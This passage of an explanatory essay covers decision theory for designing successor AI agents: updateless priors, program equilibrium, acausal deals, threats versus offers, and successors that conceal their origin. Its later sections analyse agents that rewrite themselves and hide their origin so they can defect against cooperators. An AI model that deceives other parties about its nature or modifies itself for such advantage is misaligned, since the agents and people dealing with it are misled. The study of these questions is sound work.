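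Demski answers that this fails for "nosy neighbors", his term for hypotheses under which events in other possible worlds also matter. If rainbows made in any possible world matter under the first hypothesis, and puppies made in any possible world matter under the second, then always making rainbows scores 200 under the first and 0 under the second, for an average of 100. Making whichever turns out to matter still averages 95, so the agent makes rainbows even after learning that puppies are what matters in its own world.

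Demski's remedy is to let the prior change. At any given time, the agent follows UDT with beliefs that lag behind its evidence but eventually reflect all of it. Such an agent would pay Omega for a while and then stop. Demski uses the proposal to show what an agent has to give up if it never updates, and doesn't insist on it as a rule of rationality.

He also sketches a justification based on bargaining between the heads and tails outcomes. Suppose the agent starts with $500 and Omega will come five times. A fair bargain might maximise the product of the agent's final wealth in the two cases.

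| Times the agent pays | Wealth after tails | Wealth after heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice, whereas an agent maximising average wealth would pay all five times. Demski admits the argument is loose. The agent in the heads outcome has nothing to offer the agent in the tails outcome in return, so the bargain would have to be part of some larger exchange.

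Critics said that this approach still faces the original trade-off. The agent must still choose whether to let each discovery change the deal, and a partner who foresees that the agent will stop keeping the deal after a few weeks will reward it only for those weeks. Demski agreed, but he thinks keeping some deals and learning from the rest is better than either extreme. A parent designing a successor may therefore do better with a promise that has an end date than with a permanent one made on poor information.

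### Whether updateless agents would stay updateless

Demski imagined a critic objecting that an agent with a changing prior would be tempted to bind its later self, while an agent following UDT would not. He answered in 2024 that he knew of no proof that a UDT agent would not modify itself. He suspected that a UDT agent with a broad prior would notice that it had trouble learning and rewrite itself.

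Finnveden doubts the claim for another reason. As in Alice's case, an agent may not want its successor to be guided by correlations that the agent doesn't share. A person deciding today how to program an AI probably correlates mostly with other people, while the system that AI becomes a thousand years later may correlate mostly with other superintelligent systems. Demski replied that any proof of stability will rest on assumptions, and that he would expect to need the sort that rules out this case.

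In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski and two co-authors sketch such proofs. The simplest concerns the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once. For any policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. If the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies do equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

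Demski and his co-authors find this unsatisfying, because one calculation settles everything in advance, leaving no later decision for the agent to trust. They want a proof for an agent that knows how it will decide but not what it will decide. They give one for the version of UDT that chooses one response at a time, provided each self-modification changes only one response and the agent has no trouble coordinating with itself. The agent must also judge the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

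These results don't answer Finnveden's doubt, because they assume that forcing a later act by self-modification is worth the same as pretending to self-modify and then taking the same act anyway. The assumption fails in Alice's case, since her program's free choice is evidence about Bob's program and her decision to fix that choice isn't. The proofs also leave out limits on computing power. An agent's earliest beliefs about mathematics may be almost arbitrary, and Demski and his co-authors have only conjectures about how it could be updateless without letting those beliefs dictate its choices.

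A proof that updateless agents are stable wouldn't show that other agents have a reason to become updateless. Dai describes a population made up mostly of UDT agents, with a few CDT agents that nobody can identify, in which random pairs play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If any opponent has a 90% chance of being a UDT agent, then with the payoffs used earlier, the UDT agents cooperate and average 1.8, because they would average only 1 if they all defected. A CDT agent defects and averages 2.8. It has no reason to become updateless, because the UDT agents can't tell it apart from themselves and already cooperate with it.

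## What the other party must know about the successor

The CDT agent in Dai's population does well only because its opponents can't tell that it is a CDT agent. If they could read its code, they would defect against it, and it would score 1 instead of averaging 2.8. It would then have an ordinary causal reason to turn itself into an agent that others cooperate with. Whether an agent benefits from building a deal-keeping successor therefore depends on what the other party can find out about that successor.

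### Successors that can read each other's code

Suppose two parents each write a program to play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs a move, and the parents receive the usual scores. Game theorists treat the choice of program as a game in its own right. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither parent could score higher by switching programs while the other's stays the same.

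The simplest program that achieves cooperation follows one rule:

if the opponent's program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect.

Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each proposed, in the 1980s, a program that cooperates only if the other player's program has the same text as its own. The program can make this comparison because programmers know how to write code that reproduces its own text.

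If the other parent has submitted this program, a parent that submits the same text scores 2. The program defects against any other text, so submitting one scores 1 at best. A CDT parent therefore submits the deal-keeper too, without assuming that its choice reveals anything about the other parent's. It treats the other parent's program as fixed, but that program will read whatever the parent submits, so the parent's choice causes the program's move. In the inequality bδ > c, δ is 1, b is the 2 points gained from the other side's cooperation, and c is the 1 point given up by cooperating.

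The parent also risks very little if it doesn't know what the other parent has submitted. If the other program is the matching one with probability r, submitting the matching program scores r points more, on average, than submitting a program that always defects, provided any other opponent would treat the two programs alike.

A program like this can keep a deal without reasoning about correlations, and Oesterheld mentions it as a "hard-wired" alternative. He imagines a planet where creatures keep meeting near copies of themselves in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma and reproduce in proportion to their winnings. Although selection responds only to causal effects, it would favour creatures that cooperate with near copies and defect against everyone else. These creatures could arrive at this behaviour through sophisticated reasoning or follow a simple built-in rule.

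If the programs can't read each other, the causal reason disappears. In an online discussion, one participant imagined two people who each design an AI system to play a series of games, ending with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the systems can't see each other's code. The participant thought the designers could reasonably want their systems to defect, even if that meant adding an exception to a system that otherwise followed an updateless theory.

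### When the programs don't match exactly

Exact matching is fragile because a single extra space in one program makes both defect. Two parents who can talk can agree on a text, but the parties to an acausal deal must arrive at it separately. If there are ten equally natural ways to write the program and each parent picks one at random, they match one time in ten and average 1.1, barely more than two defectors would score.

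Later programs avoid this problem by examining what the opponent does instead of how its code is written. One of them searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two such programs meet, what each one does depends on what it can prove about the other, so it isn't obvious that either will find a proof.

The proof search succeeds because of Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble in the five-and-ten problem. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If S has a proof, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and S will be true. The axioms can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem they can also prove S. Both programs therefore cooperate, even if their code is quite different. In the simplest version they can search for as long as they like, but logicians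 have extended the result to programs with limited resources.

Nobody can exploit this program as long as its axioms are consistent, because it never cooperates with an opponent that will defect. A CDT parent facing it should again submit a cooperator. But the program still fails to cooperate with the older one, which requires an exact match. The older program defects because the texts differ, so the newer one finds no proof of cooperation and defects too, and both score 1.

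Another program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that move. When two of these programs play each other, each simulation starts another until one cooperates immediately, and all the earlier ones copy that move. If ε is 5%, the chain has an average length of 20.

The program has to be slightly generous for the chain to end, so a defector can take some advantage of it. A program that always defects would score

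3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε,

which is 1.1 when ε is 5%, compared with 2 for cooperating. With these scores, defecting doesn't pay as long as ε is below one half.

Programs that read each other's code can also keep very unequal deals, since reading code makes deals possible but doesn't determine how the parties divide the gains. By a general theorem, a pair of average scores is possible in a program equilibrium if some combination of moves would produce it and each player gets more than the minimum the other could force on it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1. Suppose A always cooperates and B cooperates 60% of the time. A averages 1.2 and B averages 2.4, so two programs that insist on exactly these terms, and defect against anything else, are in equilibrium. A CDT parent facing B's program will accept these terms, since 1.2 is better than 1.

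Knowing more about the other side can even prevent cooperation. One participant in an online discussion described a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents that reason logically, where the agent that moves second has enough computing power to work out the first one's move. Once it knows that move, it sees no connection between the move and its own choice, so it defects. The first agent expects this and defects too. Another participant answered that the second agent could, without running the first to the end, prove a general fact about how the first agent's move depends on the second's, as the proof-searching program does. Knowing this dependence gives the second agent a reason to cooperate that it may not have if it knows only the move.

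### Partners that nobody can reach

In some acausal deals, neither party will ever read anything of the other's. Oesterheld's paper on cooperation across the multiverse, for example, is about agents too far apart for any signal to pass between them.

He describes an agent that cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a place where little suffering remains. It can do 1 more unit of good by its own standards, or create a flourishing society that produces 100 units of what other agents value, such as art and science. Somewhere else, an agent that cares about art has few ways left to make its world more interesting but could easily relieve a lot of suffering. Each would do better if both helped. Neither can check whether the other has helped, but they don't need to if each has grounds to think the other reasons about such choices in the same way.

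If those were the only two agents, and each could give up 1 unit to give the other 100, an EDT parent would want its successor to help if the parent's choice made the other agent's help more than 1 percentage point more likely. A CDT parent would want its successor to keep the unit however similar the two agents were.

To explain why, Oesterheld starts with a case in which a CDT agent does commit itself. One morning, the predictor Omega tells the agent that tomorrow it will play his twenty-person donation game for a thousand times the usual prizes. The other nineteen players will be copies of the agent that Omega makes tonight. Omega leaves behind a book on how to commit to anything by self-hypnosis. If the agent does nothing, all twenty players will take the money and get $5,000 each. If it spends the day hypnotising itself into giving, the copies will inherit the commitment and each player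 will get $38,000. A CDT agent will therefore use the book to commit itself to giving, even if it cares nothing for its copies.

The agent could also make a general commitment of this kind, but Oesterheld says that even this isn't enough for the purposes of his paper. The commitment covers only copies made from the agent's future self, and a distant agent was not made from any version of this agent.

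It is hard to say when a deal with such a distant agent starts. It might be when the distant agent settles on its policy, when the local agent works out that such partners probably exist, or when one of them first gives something up. None of these dates matters to a CDT parent, because it can't influence the distant agent at any of them. In Omega's game, the parent acts today because it can still influence the copies until tonight. The distant agent's way of reasoning comes from a separate history, so the parent can never shape it. In the causal sense, the deal therefore never starts, even if we call it a future deal.

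Oesterheld's exception for the many-worlds interpretation covers only an agent's own descendants, not strangers. On that interpretation, the universe keeps splitting into branches that contain near copies of the agent. If a branch splits off after the agent commits itself, the copy in that branch inherits the commitment, so the original agent causes what the copy does. Oesterheld adds that an agent has a causal reason to commit its selves of tomorrow and of thirty years from now to cooperate. A CDT agent could therefore arrange cooperation among a huge number of its descendants. But they would probably want much the same things, so they would have less to gain from one another than agents with different goals would.

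A CDT agent might also help distant agents because it isn't certain that CDT is correct. Suppose a million distant agents face the same kind of choice, and helping makes each of them 0.1 percentage points more likely to produce 100 units for this agent. Under EDT, helping is worth 100,000 units. An agent that gave EDT only a 1% chance of being right, and weighted the theories by their probability, would value helping at 1,000 units and would give up 1 unit to do it. Oesterheld cites an argument by Johannes Treutlein that in a large enough universe the non-causal theories always dominate such calculations. This might persuade a person who doubts CDT, but it gives no reason to a parent that simply follows CDT, and a causal theorist could deny that anyone should weigh decision theories against each other in this way.

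### Deals with agents that don't exist

Some people would extend acausal deals to agents that might have existed but don't. They propose that every agent should follow the agreement that all possible agents would have made before knowing which of them would exist. In a 2017 series of posts, also called *Acausal Trade*, Stuart Armstrong argues that an existing agent gains nothing by committing to this agreement.

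Suppose Omega tells an agent with goal V that there was a 50% chance that an agent with some quite different goal, V′, would have come into existence in its place. The deal is that whichever agent exists gives up 1 unit of its own goal to produce 10 units of the other's. Judged by V before the matter was settled, the deal is worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5.

But the agent with goal V does exist, so it would give up 1 and receive nothing. The arithmetic is the same as in counterfactual mugging, but there the agent might have committed itself before the coin landed. This agent could not have, because it didn't exist yet. Armstrong compares the deal to insurance against never existing, which an agent can only buy once it already exists.

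He thinks an agent that first hears of counterfactual mugging after losing the toss has no reason to pay either. To support this, he replaces the coin with the fact that 17 × 19 = 323. The agent may be unsure of the product for a moment and could use that moment to commit to paying. He thinks it should obviously do the multiplication before deciding whether to commit. By the same reasoning, an agent that finds it has been lucky enough to exist has no reason to give the luck back.

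An updateless agent would answer that it doesn't need to have committed in advance. It acts as it would have chosen to act from the earlier standpoint, even if no one was there to make a commitment. Armstrong's argument shows that an agent without this disposition would never have a reason to acquire it, but not that an agent with it is making a mistake. He concludes that people have no obligation to adopt the disposition or to build it into the agents they create.

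The updateless answer also requires a prior that leaves open whether the agent exists. No earlier version of the agent held that prior, so someone has to choose to give it to the agent. If the designer instead gives the agent a prior in which its existence is certain, the agent can be updateless about every coin toss and still turn down the deal.

Armstrong allows some exceptions. If someone simulated both possible agents before creating either, the simulated agents might benefit from a deal, as might an agent unsure whether it was one of them. A large network of agents could enforce the agreement on everyone else. And if every possible world is real, as some philosophers believe, the other agent exists and the arrangement is an ordinary acausal deal.

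Parents can sometimes arrange this insurance in time, because they exist before their successors do. Suppose an unreliable rewrite will give the successor goal V or goal V′, each with a 50% chance, and the parent can install only an instruction that applies in either case. A parent with goal V would gain 4.5 units on average by telling the successor to give up 1 unit of its own goal whenever doing so produces 10 units of the other. The parent would have ordinary causal reasons to do this, since the instruction affects both of the successors it might create.

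### Offers and threats

A successor that responds to what others predict also gives them a way to manipulate it. If an extortionist can predict that it would give in, she has a reason to threaten it. A parent that wants the gains from deals therefore has to consider whether its successor's disposition will also invite manipulation.

Defenders of LDT say that keeping deals doesn't require giving in to threats. One of them wrote online that an agent should accept the kinds of offers it wants to encourage. Such an agent would trade silver for gold at a rate that benefits both sides, because it wants more proposals like that. If somebody resolved to destroy everything unless the agent paid a ransom, it would refuse, even if it would die as a result, because it doesn't want to encourage such threats.

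An LDT agent doesn't need a separate principle to reach these decisions, because it already takes account of the forecast that led the other party to approach it. If it would accept a good trade, the trader approaches it and both gain, but if it would pay a ransom, the extortionist approaches it and it loses. Schwarz discusses a case called Blackmail in which functional decision theory recommends letting the secret out instead of paying to keep it. A causal parent could similarly protect its successor by giving it a strong taste for revenge, as long as potential blackmailers would find out about this trait.

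Refusing helps only if the other party's decision to make the threat depends on what the agent would do. An LDT agent might therefore pay a blackmailer who often mistook refusers for payers. It might also pay one who had resolved to threaten everybody, since refusing wouldn't deter her.

A CDT parent's successor is safe from one kind of extortion. Suppose a distant agent can never observe the successor, but will harm something the parent cares about unless it predicts that the successor will serve the agent's goals. The parent thinks its choice of successor can't affect what the agent does, so it builds one that ignores the demand. A distant agent that understands this gains nothing by making the threat. For the same reason, the parent also loses deals with partners it can't reach.

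Other successors need some way to tell threats from offers, and there is no definition that everyone accepts. Suppose a neighbour can build a noisy workshop that would cost the agent $500, and she agrees not to build it in return for $400. If the workshop would earn her $300, she would build it if nobody paid her, and the payment leaves each of them $100 better off than the workshop would. If the workshop would lose her $50, its only use to her is as a way to get the $400, and she wouldn't build it if she knew that the agent would refuse to pay.

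The test applied to the two buttons compares the agent's position with the one it would be in if the other party had never existed. By that test, both demands are threats, since the agent is $400 poorer than it would be without a neighbour. Another test uses a different baseline, which is what the other party would have done if nobody could pay her. This separates the two cases, but the agent has to know her private reasons to apply it, and she will want the agent to believe that the workshop is profitable.

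An agent that demands money not to build a noisy workshop could edit its own goals so that it enjoys noise and would build the workshop if nobody paid. Its demand would then count as an honest offer, even though it made the change only to get the money. The definition of an honest offer could instead depend on what the agent wanted before the change, but the agent might have made an earlier change for the same purpose, so someone would have to decide how far back to look.

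Comparing a proposal with no dealings doesn't determine whether its terms are fair either. Player B's program insists on 2.4 points and leaves A with 1.2, which is more than the 1 point A would get from mutual defection. The proposal looks like an offer compared with mutual defection, but like extortion compared with an equal split. Kokotajlo's two AI systems clashed over this sort of question. A parent that tells its successor to refuse all threats therefore leaves much of what counts as a threat unspecified.

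### Successors that conceal their origin

The other party's response may depend on the successor's origin as well as its behavior. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. A defender of LDT argued online that an LDT agent could reject any offer below $9.99 from a CDT agent. Knowing that a lower offer would fail, the CDT agent would offer $9.99 and keep one cent.

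According to this argument, the CDT agent can't get a better deal by building a successor that demands more. The LDT agent has already worked out what a CDT agent would build, and it will keep refusing lower offers from any successor. The CDT agent treats that policy as fixed. It expects that a successor that demands more would get nothing and a compliant one would get a cent, so it builds the compliant one, as the LDT agent predicted.

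Others in the discussion replied that this requires the LDT agent to know the successor's history. Suppose the successor can hide its origin with probability h, in which case the LDT agent accepts an equal split. A successor that always proposes an equal split then averages 5h dollars, which is more than the compliant successor gets if h is above 0.2%. If the LDT agent demanded only $8, the compliant successor would keep $2, and h would have to be above 40%. An LDT agent that isn't sure it can recognise such successors therefore does better with a more modest demand.

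It may also be hard to say which agents count as descendants of a CDT agent. One critic pointed out that people who reason causally have been around for a long time, so almost any AI system has a CDT agent among its ancestors. If the LDT agent treats some kinds of newly built agent fairly, a CDT parent will build one of those. The defender replied that son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, which others could recognise by how it works.

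An LDT agent can also gain by hiding its origin. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* calls the puzzle about mixed populations "2TDT-1CDT", after a three-player version that people worked through in an earlier online exchange. In that version, Omega has built two AI systems that follow timeless decision theory and can't modify themselves. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples. A designer submits a third player, and the two systems can read its source code. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither knows which opponent it has. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0.

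If the designer submits a CDT player, each timeless system has an even chance of facing it. Cooperating is worth 2.5 on average, because the other timeless system will cooperate too, and defecting is worth 1. So the timeless systems cooperate and the CDT player gets 6, while a timeless player would get only 5. A designer that follows timeless decision theory should apparently submit a CDT player, and one that plays the game itself should first turn itself into an agent that defects.

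This looks like a counterexample to the claim that a timeless agent has no reason to modify itself in a fair problem. A defender of the theory replied that the two systems could adopt a policy of defecting whenever they see a CDT player, to discourage designers from submitting one.

| Third player | The two systems tolerate CDT players | The two systems punish CDT players |
|---|---|---|
| Timeless agent | 5 | 5 |
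| CDT agent | 6 | 1 |

Which successor is best depends on the two systems' policy, which the rules of the game don't determine. A timeless agent could try to influence that policy by resolving to become a CDT agent even if the systems would punish it. The proposer of the game thought this resolution would be credible if everyone knew that Omega usually invited players that had been CDT agents from the start. The two systems see a player's code only after any modification, so they can't tell a convert from an agent that was CDT from the start and have to punish both or neither.

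Whether the systems would punish CDT players depends on g, the proportion of players that began as timeless agents and would convert to CDT if they could get away with it. Assume the rest are original CDT agents, which can't change. If the systems tolerate CDT players, they average 2.5 points per game. If they punish them, the timeless agents don't convert, so the systems get 5 points in games with timeless agents and 1 in games with original CDT agents. Punishing therefore averages 1 + 4g points, which is better than 2.5 when g is above 37.5%. If g is lower, the systems tolerate CDT players, and a timeless agent that converts gains a point by passing for an original CDT agent. Otherwise, it loses 4 points by converting.

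Another participant in the exchange similarly argued that even if a convert looks exactly like an original CDT agent, others can infer that an agent with that appearance is probably a convert. The disguise becomes less useful as more agents adopt it, and original CDT agents suffer as well.

In *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, Yudkowsky (2016) discusses the population of one CDT agent and 99 LDT agents. With the scores used earlier, the CDT agent gets 3 a game, but it would get 1 if the others could recognise it.

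The defender in the earlier exchange didn't think such results made CDT the better theory, because a piece of cardboard with "defect" written on it would do equally well, and nobody would call it rational. That is a reasonable defence of LDT as an account of good reasoning. But a parent wants a successor that gets good results, so it might reasonably choose one that always defects.

An agent can gain by misleading the other players about its origin only if they have different goals. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* observes that if every player has the same goal, they can all follow UDT and get the best possible result, and none of them could do better by acting differently. The Prisoner's Dilemma is different because each player cares only about its own score.

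Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an LDT parent has to consider how many other parents are reasoning as it does. Suppose a proportion s of a large population comes from parents whose choice of successor will match its own, and everyone else is an LDT agent that can't tell the players apart. If these parents all submit defectors, and the rest of the population goes on cooperating, each defector averages

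3(1 − s) + s = 3 − 2s.

If they all submit cooperators, each scores 2. Submitting a defector is therefore better only if s is below one half. If s is above one half, the rest of the population would also stop cooperating, because cooperating would earn them an average of only 2(1 − s), less than the 1 point they could get by defecting. A CDT parent ignores s because its choice doesn't cause the others' choices, so it submits a defector whatever the value of s.
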